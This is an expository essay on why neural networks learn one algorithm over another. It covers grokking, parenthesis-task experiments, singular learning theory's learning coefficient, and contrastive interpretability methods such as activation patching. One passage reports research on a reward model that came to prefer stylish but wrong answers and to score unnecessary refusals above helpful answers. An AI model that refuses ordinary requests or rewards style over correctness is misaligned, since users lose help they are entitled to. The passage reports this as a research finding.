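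Weight decay seems to have an effect like this in modular addition. Networks often memorize the training sums first and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. In five of Sager and colleagues' standard runs, every network fitted the training sums within 100 passes through the data but took between 1,250 and 1,500 to reach 95 per cent test accuracy. Memorizing and calculating both give the right answers on the training sums. A common explanation of the switch is that calculating needs less weight to give equally confident answers, so weight decay favours it.

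Sager and colleagues found some support for this by trying nine training setups, some of which did not follow the true gradient. They measured how much weight remained in directions that had no effect on the training answers. This amount averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 in the setups whose networks learned to answer new sums, and was between 26 and 135 in those whose networks only memorized. Within a single setup, however, it did not predict which networks would succeed, so it is not the whole explanation.

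### Whether a richer objective always breaks the tie

Someone who explains the result by loss could reply that two algorithms never tie on everything that training favours. If their losses are equal, one will have smaller weights, be simpler, or lie closer to the initial weights. On this view, the network learned A because A was better once these other properties are counted along with loss.

We can always find such a standard, which weakens the reply. For any algorithm A, we can invent a score that A alone maximizes, such as closeness to A. We could have invented a score favouring B in the same way if training had led to B. A richer objective explains the outcome only if training actually followed it, which needs separate evidence.

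Sometimes training does minimize a richer objective, but that objective only restates a cause we already knew about. In the two-weight example without weight decay, training ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point, so we could say that it minimizes loss first and distance from the starting weights second. But we already knew that the starting weights made the difference between runs.

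When the objective does include something new, experimenters can change it alone and see whether the result changes. Sager and colleagues did this with their concentrated and spread-out circuits. Making the gradients equal had spread the calculation across the layer, but it had also changed the size of each neuron's gradient relative to its weight decay. To separate the two effects, they left the gradients alone and rescaled only the weight decay, neuron by neuron. The calculation still spread to 99 per cent of the layer. When they rescaled gradient and decay together, keeping their ratio as it was in standard training, the calculation effectively used only about 57 per cent of the layer. The change in ratio had therefore caused the spread. They could not have found this by comparing the finished networks' total scores, because the training loss and overall weight size were almost the same.

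## What made networks learn one algorithm rather than the other

To find out why their circuits spread, Sager and colleagues changed one part of training and left the rest alone. Researchers can use the same approach to show why a network learns Nested rather than Equal-Count, by training many networks under different conditions and seeing which conditions change the algorithm learned. Li and colleagues varied both the networks and the training. Wang and Murfet later kept the networks' design fixed and changed the training data.

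### Three ways of treating unfamiliar strings

The 270 networks differed in depth, weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01) and number of attention heads per layer (two or four). Heads are attention units that work side by side. All the networks did well on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings such as `))((`, a low score means a network leans towards Equal-Count, and a high score means it leans towards Nested.

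Li and colleagues compared the networks' answers string by string and found that the networks fell into distinct groups. One group scored close to 0, and another scored high, often around 90 per cent. Only three networks rejected every unfamiliar string, so saying that a network "learned Nested" is usually an approximation.

The researchers had not planned for the third group, whose networks accepted unfamiliar strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. This rule, First-Symbol, scores about 55 per cent on unfamiliar strings because about that share of them begin with a closing parenthesis. It would do badly on familiar strings because it accepts half of the false ones. These networks must therefore have had a better method for familiar strings, but for some reason that method did not determine their answers on unfamiliar ones.

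Li and colleagues suggest that First-Symbol is left over from early in training, when it was useful, and that the networks later learned to override it only on familiar strings. Weight decay should help to remove such leftovers, and the results are consistent with this. Of the 30 networks with one layer and no weight decay, 18 followed First-Symbol, and no other networks did. Every one-layer network with weight decay followed Equal-Count. Many of the one-layer networks that ended with Equal-Count had also scored about 55 per cent for a while during training. The question "Why Nested rather than Equal-Count?" rests on a false assumption for the 18 networks that kept First-Symbol, because they learned neither.

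### Depth, width and weight decay

The number of layers made a large difference.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every unfamiliar string | Followed First-Symbol | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

No one-layer network learned Nested, so having a second layer is a little like having syphilis in the paresis example. It explains why a particular two-layer network learned Nested when a one-layer network did not, but not why one three-layer network learned Nested and another learned Equal-Count, since both had a second layer.

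Adding layers did not consistently make networks more likely to learn Nested. Only 2 per cent of the two-layer networks scored below 20 per cent, but 20 of the 90 three-layer networks scored below 10 per cent. The number of heads per layer had no detectable effect at any depth, so it does not explain which algorithm the networks learned here.

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. Every LSTM scored above 60 per cent, and none learned Equal-Count. A running memory seems well suited to tracking the height of the path, but the LSTMs also had more weights, about 250,000 against at most 153,000 for the other networks, so this comparison is harder to interpret than the one between depths.

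More surprisingly, weight decay made Nested more common in two-layer networks but Equal-Count more common in networks with one or three layers. With the stronger weight decay setting, all the two-layer networks learned Nested.

People often explain results like these by saying that weight decay pushes a network towards the simpler rule, which works here only if the simpler rule depends on the network's depth. The two rules were the same at every depth, so Nested would have to be simpler than Equal-Count for a two-layer network and more complicated for a three-layer one. That is possible, since a rule that is short to state may be hard to build from a given set of parts. But without a separate measure of simplicity, we can identify the simpler rule only by seeing which one the network learned, so simplicity can't explain why the network learned it.

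Chance also had a large effect. Networks with identical settings could score more than 90 percentage points apart, and the starting weights and the order of the data mattered about equally.

### A sign of the rule that works against it

Li and colleagues next looked inside a network as it read familiar strings, to try to tell which rule it had learned. A network gives its answer at an end marker after the last parenthesis. At that marker, some heads attend differently to positions where the path is below zero than to the other positions. In `()))`, for example, such a head would give the last two symbols clearly more or clearly less attention than the first two.

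Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a head of this kind scored above 50 per cent on the unfamiliar strings. The absence of such a head is weaker evidence, because about a third of the networks that scored above 50 per cent had none.

A network's settings predicted whether it learned Nested even better than its heads did, but only for combinations of depth and weight decay that the prediction had drawn on. Given one network that learned Nested and one that did not, a prediction from depth, width and weight decay ranked them correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a prediction from the heads. For other combinations, predictions from the settings were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 73 per cent for predictions from the heads.

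To test whether the heads produce the Nested behaviour, the researchers forced every head in a network to spread its attention evenly. The effect depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the positions below zero, and networks with these heads followed Nested less closely after the change, as expected. Sign-matching heads attend to the positions below zero only if the path also ends below zero, and otherwise attend to the rest. Networks with these heads followed Nested *more* closely after the change.

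A sign-matching head is therefore good evidence that a network learned Nested, even though it interferes with Nested on the strings that matter. Van Fraassen's falling barometer likewise predicts a storm without causing it, though it does not interfere with the storm. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a by-product of learning Nested, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The result holds when we sort heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. If we sort them by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing either type's patterns tends to lower the score. One likely reason is that about a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to favouring the positions below zero when the strings are unfamiliar.

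The researchers found a similar sign in a second task, with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so a network can form the correct question with either of two rules: move the first auxiliary to the front, or move the main one. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

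All 79 networks had the same design and differed essentially only in their seeds. They performed perfectly on familiar sentences but again split into two groups on unfamiliar ones. In 59 networks, a head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main auxiliary, and about three quarters of these networks mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences too. This time, removing the attention pattern had average effects of less than one percentage point. The heads were still a useful sign of the rule, but there was no evidence that they helped or hindered it.

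### Measuring simplicity by the size of a region

Because weight decay has opposite effects at different depths, we need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which rule won. Wang and Murfet use one from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Their measure is based on how much freedom the weights have around a solution.

Some settings near a trained network's weights raise its loss by less than a small amount ε. The volume of the region they fill shrinks as ε does, roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is lower, the volume shrinks more slowly, and more of the nearby settings work almost as well as the trained one.

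In the two-weight model, for example, the loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², so the settings with a loss below 0.01 form a strip in which the weights sum to between 0.9 and 1.1. For a loss below 0.0001, the sum must be between 0.99 and 1.01. When the loss threshold ε is a hundred times smaller, the strip is ten times narrower, so its area is proportional to ε^½ and λ = ½.

Suppose we add a second training case, with inputs 1 and 0 and a target of 0.5. Only the weights (0.5, 0.5) fit both cases. The settings that almost fit form a small ellipse around that point. This region shrinks in two directions as ε decreases, instead of one as before, so its area is proportional to ε and λ = 1.

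*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes the learning coefficient as a weighted count of the directions in which the weights can move. A direction counts as ½ if the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, ¼ if it rises only with the fourth power, and 0 if it doesn't change. A network with 100,000 weights could therefore have a coefficient as high as 50,000, but most networks have much lower coefficients because many directions have no effect on the loss.

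The coefficient has an advantage over the total size of the weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that it stays the same under any smooth change in how we describe the weights, such as a change of units. It does depend on the network and the data, so the same rule can have a low coefficient in a two-layer network and a high one in a three-layer network, which the results for weight decay seem to require. We would need to measure the coefficients of Nested and Equal-Count to know whether their order actually reverses between depths.

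### The odds between two solutions

The coefficient matters because of its implications for a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior distribution over all possible settings of the weights. The learner multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−*nL*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the setting's average loss on them. It then rescales the probabilities so that they total 1, which gives the posterior. Settings with a high loss end up with very little probability.

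To compare two solutions, A and B, we need the total probability near each one. Around A, the settings that keep most of their probability are those whose loss is within about 1/*n* of A's own loss, *L*_A. By the definition of the coefficient, the volume of this region is roughly (1/*n*)^λ_A, or *n*^(−λ_A). The total probability near A is therefore roughly proportional to

e^(−*nL*_A) × *n*^(−λ_A)

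The negative logarithm of this quantity is the free energy of A:

*F*_A ≈ *nL*_A + λ_A log *n*

A lower free energy means a higher probability. Subtracting A's free energy from B's gives the logarithm of the odds of A over B:

log odds ≈ *n*(*L*_B − *L*_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log *n*

The approximation leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log *n*. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), the prior only multiplies the odds by a constant, which matters less as *n* grows.

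Suppose there are a million training examples and B's coefficient is higher than A's by 2. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the second term is 27.6.

| Loss of A compared with B | First term | Second term | Log odds of A over B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0 | 27.6 | 27.6 | a trillion to 1 for A |
| higher by 0.00001 | −10 | 27.6 | 17.6 | about 45 million to 1 for A |
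| higher by 0.00005 | −50 | 27.6 | −22.4 | about 5 billion to 1 for B |

If the losses are exactly equal, the coefficients favour A almost completely. But a difference in loss of only about 0.000028 cancels their effect. Loss also matters more relative to the coefficients as the data grow, because *n* rises much faster than log *n*. In the second row, where A's loss is higher by 0.00001, B overtakes A at about three million examples. A Bayesian learner should therefore move from simple, less accurate solutions to complex, more accurate ones as it sees more data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends this prediction to systems that learn from rewards.

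Differences in the coefficients can explain why a network learned A rather than B, even though the two have the same loss. The coefficients describe the shape of the loss around each solution, which an explanation by loss, as defined earlier, leaves out. But some solutions have the same coefficient as well as the same loss. In the two-weight model with one training case, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a coefficient of ½, and only the starting weights explain why a run ended at one rather than the other.

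### Changing the data without changing the answer

The coefficient of a solution depends on the training data, so some changes to the data may make one rule more constrained than the other. Wang and Murfet tried this with the parenthesis task. They added only strings that both rules label the same way, so a network could still get every training string right by following either rule.

They chose the strings by examining 30 two- and three-layer networks from the earlier study. For each of 1,024 training strings, they estimated how much a network's coefficient would rise or fall if that string counted for slightly more. To do this, they sampled many weight settings close to the trained ones and checked how the loss on the string varied with the overall loss. They then compared the three networks closest to Nested, which scored about 91 per cent on the unfamiliar strings, with the three closest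 to Equal-Count, which scored between 0 and 11 per cent.

Two kinds of string stood out.

- Almost-nested strings are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `()))`. The estimates suggested that more of these would raise the coefficient of Nested relative to that of Equal-Count.
- Almost-equal strings have two more parentheses of one type than of the other, and their paths spend at least as much time below zero as above it, as in `)))(`. More of these should raise the coefficient of Equal-Count relative to that of Nested.

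Almost-nested and almost-equal strings both have unequal counts, so both rules reject them. Wang and Murfet generated new examples and built two training sets. For the first, they replaced 36,600 of the original 100,000 false strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings.

The researchers first measured the coefficients of 15 existing three-layer networks on each set. They then trained 100 new networks on each set, using ten seeds for the starting weights and ten for the order of the data. The last column of the table gives the new networks' average score on the unfamiliar strings, from 0 for Equal-Count to 1 for Nested.

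| Training data | Coefficient of Nested | Coefficient of Equal-Count | Average score of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | rose substantially | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | fell substantially | fell less | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more almost-equal strings, the results shifted towards Nested, but by less. Average scores do not describe a typical network, because on the original data most networks scored low and some scored high. Wang and Murfet think the increase in almost-nested strings had a larger effect because those strings were rarer to begin with. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal.

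Final loss can't explain these shifts, because both rules fit all three training sets perfectly. The networks' design was the same too, and each set had 100 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The data caused the shifts, and the almost-nested strings are a good explanation for why none of the second hundred networks learned Nested when some of the first hundred did.

It is less certain that the changes to the data had this effect through the coefficient. For the second change, Wang and Murfet expected the almost-equal strings to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count, but the coefficients of both rules fell, and Nested's fell further. The gap still moved in the intended direction, so the new networks' scores fit the theory, but the method had not correctly predicted how this would happen. The researchers suggest that the prediction failed because their estimates hold only for very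 small changes to the data, and these changes were large.

The history of the loss could also explain the result of the first change. In an almost-nested string, the path goes below zero only at the last two symbols. A half-formed circuit for Nested, which checks for places where the path is below zero, would have few places to detect and might often be wrong. Its errors during training could then have given Equal-Count an early advantage. This explanation and the one from the coefficient may both be true, but the experiment does not separate them. Both new sets also contain many repeats and fewer of the original strings, so a useful control would be to train networks on a set with the same number of repeated false strings chosen at random.

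Wang and Murfet also used their method to control an induction circuit in a small language model with three million weights. This circuit helps the model continue a repeated phrase. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely the next time "the" appears. When the researchers gave no weight in the training loss to the words and word parts that most engaged the circuit, it almost never formed. When they gave them four times the usual weight, it formed earlier and more strongly. But loss explains this contrast fairly well, because without those words, the circuit did little to reduce the training loss. The parenthesis experiment is more informative about equally good algorithms, because both rules still fit the data perfectly after the changes.

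Vocabulary size can also affect which algorithm a network learns. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that could learn either a general rule or the usual role of each word. The test prompts reversed these roles. When words had never changed roles during training, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed the test, while models with a larger vocabulary passed.

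### Whether gradient descent follows the odds

The formula for the odds describes a Bayesian learner, but Wang and Murfet trained their networks by gradient descent. They call the link between the two "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and count their results as evidence for it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also warns that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent on small batches of examples.

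The original results on the parenthesis task give a reason for doubt. With 200,000 different training strings and equal losses, a difference of 2 between the coefficients would make the odds 40 billion to 1, and practically every network would learn the same rule. But some networks learned one rule and some learned the other. For the odds to be as even as 3 to 1, the coefficients could differ by only about 0.1. With a difference that small, the terms the formula leaves out could matter just as much. Either the two rules happen to have almost the same free energy on these data, or gradient descent does not choose between them at the odds the formula gives.

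Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider several versions of the hypothesis. They think it is "likely false" that training draws networks from the posterior, partly because gradient descent does not spread out within a region as a Bayesian learner would. They find a weaker version more reasonable, in which the chance of ending up in a low-loss region depends on the size of the larger neighbourhood that contains it. To support the general view, they cite experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low loss. On very simple tasks, these networks generalized much as trained ones did.

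That test is not feasible for larger networks. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a network equivalent to Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, is 1 in a number with about 360 million zeros.

Gradient descent may instead follow an altered version of the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue in *Almost Bayesian* that if training settles down at all, it settles into a tempered posterior, in which the odds between solutions are more or less extreme than usual. Their account also allows for how easily training can reach each solution. In experiments from an earlier version, *Almost Bayesian* (2025), gradient descent tended to find solutions with low coefficients. It favored one group of solutions more strongly than the posterior did, but the two agreed closely after tempering. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers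 chose the amount of tempering that fitted best.

Even for a Bayesian learner, the formula is only guaranteed to be accurate with enough data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post, points out that the errors can be very large for networks with many weights and a realistic amount of data. The free energy is therefore more useful for judging which way a change in the data will shift the results than for predicting how many networks will learn each rule.

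### Tests in larger models

The coefficient is hard even to measure in large models. Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, closes nested brackets. The usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the method no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they kept the weights close enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only the prior.

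Ji and colleagues instead restricted their samples to settings that preserved the predictions. They ranked the model's 144 components by coefficient and by the damage from removing each one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text. The coefficient seems to partly reflect which components the model relies on, but not reliably across different kinds of input.

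Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the same method, changing the training data, to a much larger model, a reward model with nine billion parameters. Reward models score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. They often prefer long or heavily formatted answers even when these are wrong. The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected this bias, gave each one a new weight, and retrained the model.

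Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on test questions where the worse answer had the more impressive style, and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent where the better answer did. The model had come to rely less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. The same weights had similar effects on models from the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, but much smaller effects on a model from another family.

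This experiment shows that changing the weight given to training examples can alter how a large model makes its choices, but not that coefficients decide between equally good algorithms. Wang and colleagues targeted the model's losses on the test questions, not its coefficient. Their calculation gave about 5 per cent of the comparisons a negative weight, and for these they swapped which answer counted as better. Unlike the added strings in the parenthesis task, the new data therefore sometimes rewarded different answers from the old.

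The method did let Wang and colleagues trace one failure to its cause. After the change, the model became much worse at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Its accuracy fell by 44 percentage points when the helpful answer also had the more impressive style. They suspected 2,112 comparisons in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal, because most of these had lost much of their weight. When they restored those comparisons' original weights and retrained the model, accuracy fell by only 13 points.

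## Questions about one input, one trained network and many training runs

Wang and colleagues retrained their reward model to find out how it came to score unnecessary refusals above helpful answers. Most research on the insides of networks instead studies how a finished network produces its outputs. Researchers use "why" for both, but in each case they are comparing what happened with different alternatives, and they need different evidence to answer the question.

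Why-questions in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, fall into five kinds. In the table, a mechanism is a part of the network that does a particular job, such as a circuit that checks for proper nesting.

| Question | What differs between fact and foil | What stays the same | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output rather than another on the same input? | the output | input, weights | scores for how each part of the input favours one output over the other |
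| Why this output here, when a slightly different input gives another? | the input | weights | activation patching |
| Why does the network have this mechanism now, when it did not earlier? | the stage of training | the run | checkpoints, and changes made during training |
| Why did this run learn it, when another run did not? | the random choices | data, design, method of training | runs that share some of their random choices |
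| Why do networks trained in this way usually learn it? | the data, design or method | the range of random choices | many runs under each of several conditions |

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports a similar division by Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish contrasts within one object, between two objects and between two times. The first question is a contrast within an object, the second and fourth are between objects, and the third is between times. Miller also quotes Lipton's advice that a fact and its foil should have largely similar histories, because otherwise we don't know where to start looking for the difference. Each of the five questions therefore needs its own comparison that holds as much as possible constant.

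### Two outputs for one input

Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses this example to show how an explanation changes with the foil, the word the model could have produced instead. Ordinary methods score each input word by how much it influenced the output, and they usually give the highest score to the last word, "from". That is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model produced "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The most informative word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

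One of their methods erases one input word at a time. Let *q*(barking) be the model's score for "barking" with every word present, and *q*₋ᵢ(barking) its score with word *i* erased. The contrastive importance of word *i* is

[*q*(barking) − *q*₋ᵢ(barking)] − [*q*(crying) − *q*₋ᵢ(crying)]

If erasing "dog" lowers the score for "barking" by 3 and the score for "crying" by 1, the contrastive importance of "dog" is 2. If erasing "from" lowers both scores by 4, its contrastive importance is zero, even though both outputs depended on it. The subtraction removes whatever supports the fact and the foil equally, much as Lipton's difference condition does, and Yin and Neubig cite Lipton for the idea. Erasing each word in turn is slow on long inputs, so they also offer two faster methods that estimate the effect from gradients.

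To test this, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of them grammatical. After "Many teenagers were helping", for example, "themselves" is right and "herself" is wrong because "teenagers" is plural. Across twelve patterns of this kind, the contrastive methods generally identified the deciding word, here "teenagers", better than the ordinary methods, which sometimes did no better than random scores. The contrastive methods also helped people predict which of two words the model would produce. However, the grammar test assumes that the model relies on the word that decides the answer in English grammar. If the model got "themselves" right from some other clue, an accurate explanation would score badly.

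Similar methods exist for pictures. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a heat map for "why spoonbill?" highlights the bird's body shape and colour, while one for "why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, which is longer and more curved in flamingos. The contrast adds little when the foil is very different from the correct label. For a picture of a bull mastiff, the heat map highlighted the dog's face for most of the network's other 999 labels, and it singled out the snout only when the foil was a similar breed, the boxer.

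*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to text classifiers. The method keeps only the features of the network's internal representation that separate the two labels being compared. This can show that a feature favours a label over one alternative but not over another.

### Two inputs to one network

A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of the network are responsible for the difference. They copy some of the model's activations, which are the values its units compute, from its run on one prompt into its run on the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps.

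1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the landmark.
2. Give the model the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Give it the Colosseum prompt, but at one place in the network overwrite the activations with the saved ones.
4. See how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
5. Repeat for other places in the network.

If overwriting the activations at one place moves the answer towards "Paris", those activations carry information that distinguishes the two prompts.

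*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word, expresses the result as a proportion. The clean prompt is the original question. The corrupted prompt has a different word, a different letter or both. The experimenters copy activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted one and calculate

restored share = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

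Here Δ measures performance, always judged by the clean prompt's correct answer. If Δ were 5 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after patching, the patch would have restored half of the 8-point difference.

A researcher who copies activations in only one direction between the clean and corrupted prompts can miss a part that matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted prompt shows whether they are enough to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean prompt shows whether the answer depends on them. Suppose a component C needs both A and B to work. Restoring A alone then does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone is enough and corrupting A alone does no harm.

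Some language models have backup attention heads that, like Cummins's second kidney, take over part of the work when researchers disable certain other heads. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost performance, so the original head looked much less important than it was.

A positive patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds components that distinguish the two leaders. It does not find the components that make the answer a country, because the model uses them in the same way for both prompts. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version would instead reveal where the model processes language. Setting activations to zero, an older technique, has no contrasting prompt, so it can make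 the answer wrong by removing anything the answer depends on.

Activation patching comes close to Mill's method of difference. Both inputs are real, so it avoids the harder of the two cases Miller distinguishes, in which someone has to imagine the history of a foil that never happened. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect could lead to different conclusions. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions make the model behave abnormally.

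The same method would work on a network that follows Nested. A researcher could copy activations from `(())` into the network's run on `))((`, one head at a time, and see which copy makes the network accept the second string.

### Why the mechanism is there

Suppose the researcher finds the circuit responsible. That circuit explains why the network rejects `))((` rather than accepting it, and why it rejects `))((` but accepts `(())`. Each question compares two outcomes for the same weights, and the circuit is part of those weights.

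The other three questions compare networks with different weights. We want to know why this network has the circuit when an earlier version of it, a network from another run, or most networks trained on other data may not. Describing how the circuit works, in any amount of detail, cannot answer this because we are trying to explain why the circuit is there.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish why a model gave a certain output for a certain input from why it developed that behaviour. They accept that the first question is useful, for instance to companies that are accountable for their products, but consider it limited as science. This seems a little harsh, because the first question has a complete answer of its own, and a problem arises only when someone uses that answer for the second question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also separate the two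 questions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They list six research orientations and treat work on how models learn separately from attempts to understand a model's mechanisms completely.

### Earlier and later in one run

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who also worked on *Position*, had already used the title phrase to criticize methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. Some structures in a trained network may be leftovers from early training, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects that were never useful. Someone who sees only the finished network can easily invent a purpose for them.

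In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. The classifiers did better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though these neurons seem to be exactly what a classifier needs.

She proposes repeating the analysis on several checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. She gives a detailed example in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. In models like BERT, which learn by filling in missing words, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. When the missing word is a verb, one head attends mostly to its subject and another to its object. Saphra and her colleagues wanted to know whether this pattern helps the model with grammar.

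Among 25 finished models trained from different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate significantly with performance on grammar tests. But when the researchers followed three runs through training, the pattern appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and grammar scores jumped immediately afterwards. Altering training to encourage the pattern made both changes happen earlier, while suppressing the pattern prevented its abrupt appearance and left the model poor at grammar throughout.

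The results are compatible because one compares different models and the other compares each model with itself earlier in training. If all 25 models had the pattern to a similar degree, it could not explain why some were better at grammar than others, but it could still explain why each improved during training. Saphra suggests that the models may have differed too little for an effect to show. Comparing checkpoints could not establish that the pattern caused the improvement, since something else might have caused both changes. Suppressing the pattern might also have harmed grammar in some other way. But encouraging the pattern made grammatical ability appear earlier, which is harder to explain unless one depended on the other. None of this explains why the pattern normally appears after 20,000 steps rather than 5,000.

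### Stuck runs and slow runs

Saphra's example in The Gradient shows how easily a difference between runs can be confused with a difference between points in training. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different seeds and found that the classifiers fell into distinct clusters. They could use a classifier's connections to others on the loss surface to predict how it would handle unfamiliar examples. The clusters were apparently the same basins that Juneja and colleagues found in McCoy's copies of BERT. The clustering suggested that different runs had entered different basins and stayed there.

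But one cluster might have been just an earlier stage of the other. Its members would then have moved on with more training, and the runs would have differed only in speed. To check, the team looked at several checkpoints. Classifiers near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which suggests that they really were stuck. Some others did move to the better cluster. It therefore made sense to ask why a run ended up in one cluster rather than the other if its classifier was near a centre, but for the classifiers that moved, the difference had partly been one of timing.

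Saphra does not think every claim needs this treatment. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution, and researchers can likewise show from a finished model that a neuron responds to a certain property. She also accepts that watching training is not always enough, because causal claims require experiments.

### The case for studying only the finished network

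Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend studying finished networks. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps by which it computes an output, and that researchers can extract this explanation from its internals. A good explanation must match the network's activations layer by layer, not just its outputs. By this standard, an account in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 would fail even if it always gave the right sum.

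A network's output depends only on its weights and its input. If two training runs with different histories ended with identical weights, the two networks would give the same output for every input. So once we know the weights, knowing the training history doesn't help explain any particular output.

This is right about the first two questions, and Saphra's examples do not refute it. They show that history can be good evidence about what a mechanism does, even when it isn't part of how the mechanism works. That evidence can be hard to replace. Switching off a neuron in a finished network may ruin the network's French, as she points out in Quanta Magazine, but the neuron may simply interact strongly with everything else. If the neuron and the French ability appeared at different times in training, that would be a reason to doubt that the neuron is specifically responsible for French.

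The argument does not extend to the other three questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "why does the network generalise in this specific way?" among the things researchers want to know. For a network that rejects `))((`, this could mean "by what steps does it reject the string?", which has an answer inside the network, or "why did training produce a network that rejects it?", which does not.

### Averaging over seeds and crediting the data

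Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds have decided to treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. That makes sense if they want to know what networks usually learn, but it discards the differences they would need to study to explain why one run differed from another.

The choice also affects how to describe a mechanism. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's general form stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the particular neurons involved kept changing. A claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects therefore describes one model at one point in training. But researchers can't assume that the general form is always stable, since Li and colleagues' networks learned different rules from different seeds.

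A similar confusion affects data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if we reshuffled the data and trained again. Others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how much each example affected this particular model. The results can differ because examples seen later in training have more influence. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two kinds of estimate.

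The two-weight model shows the difference. Suppose it trains once on each of two contradictory cases. Both have inputs of 1 and 1, but the correct output is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If each step is large enough to fit the current case exactly, the final output is 1 because the second case came last.

| Change | Output in the actual order | Average output over both orders |
|---|---|---|
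| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remove the case with target 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the case with target 1 | 0 | 0 |

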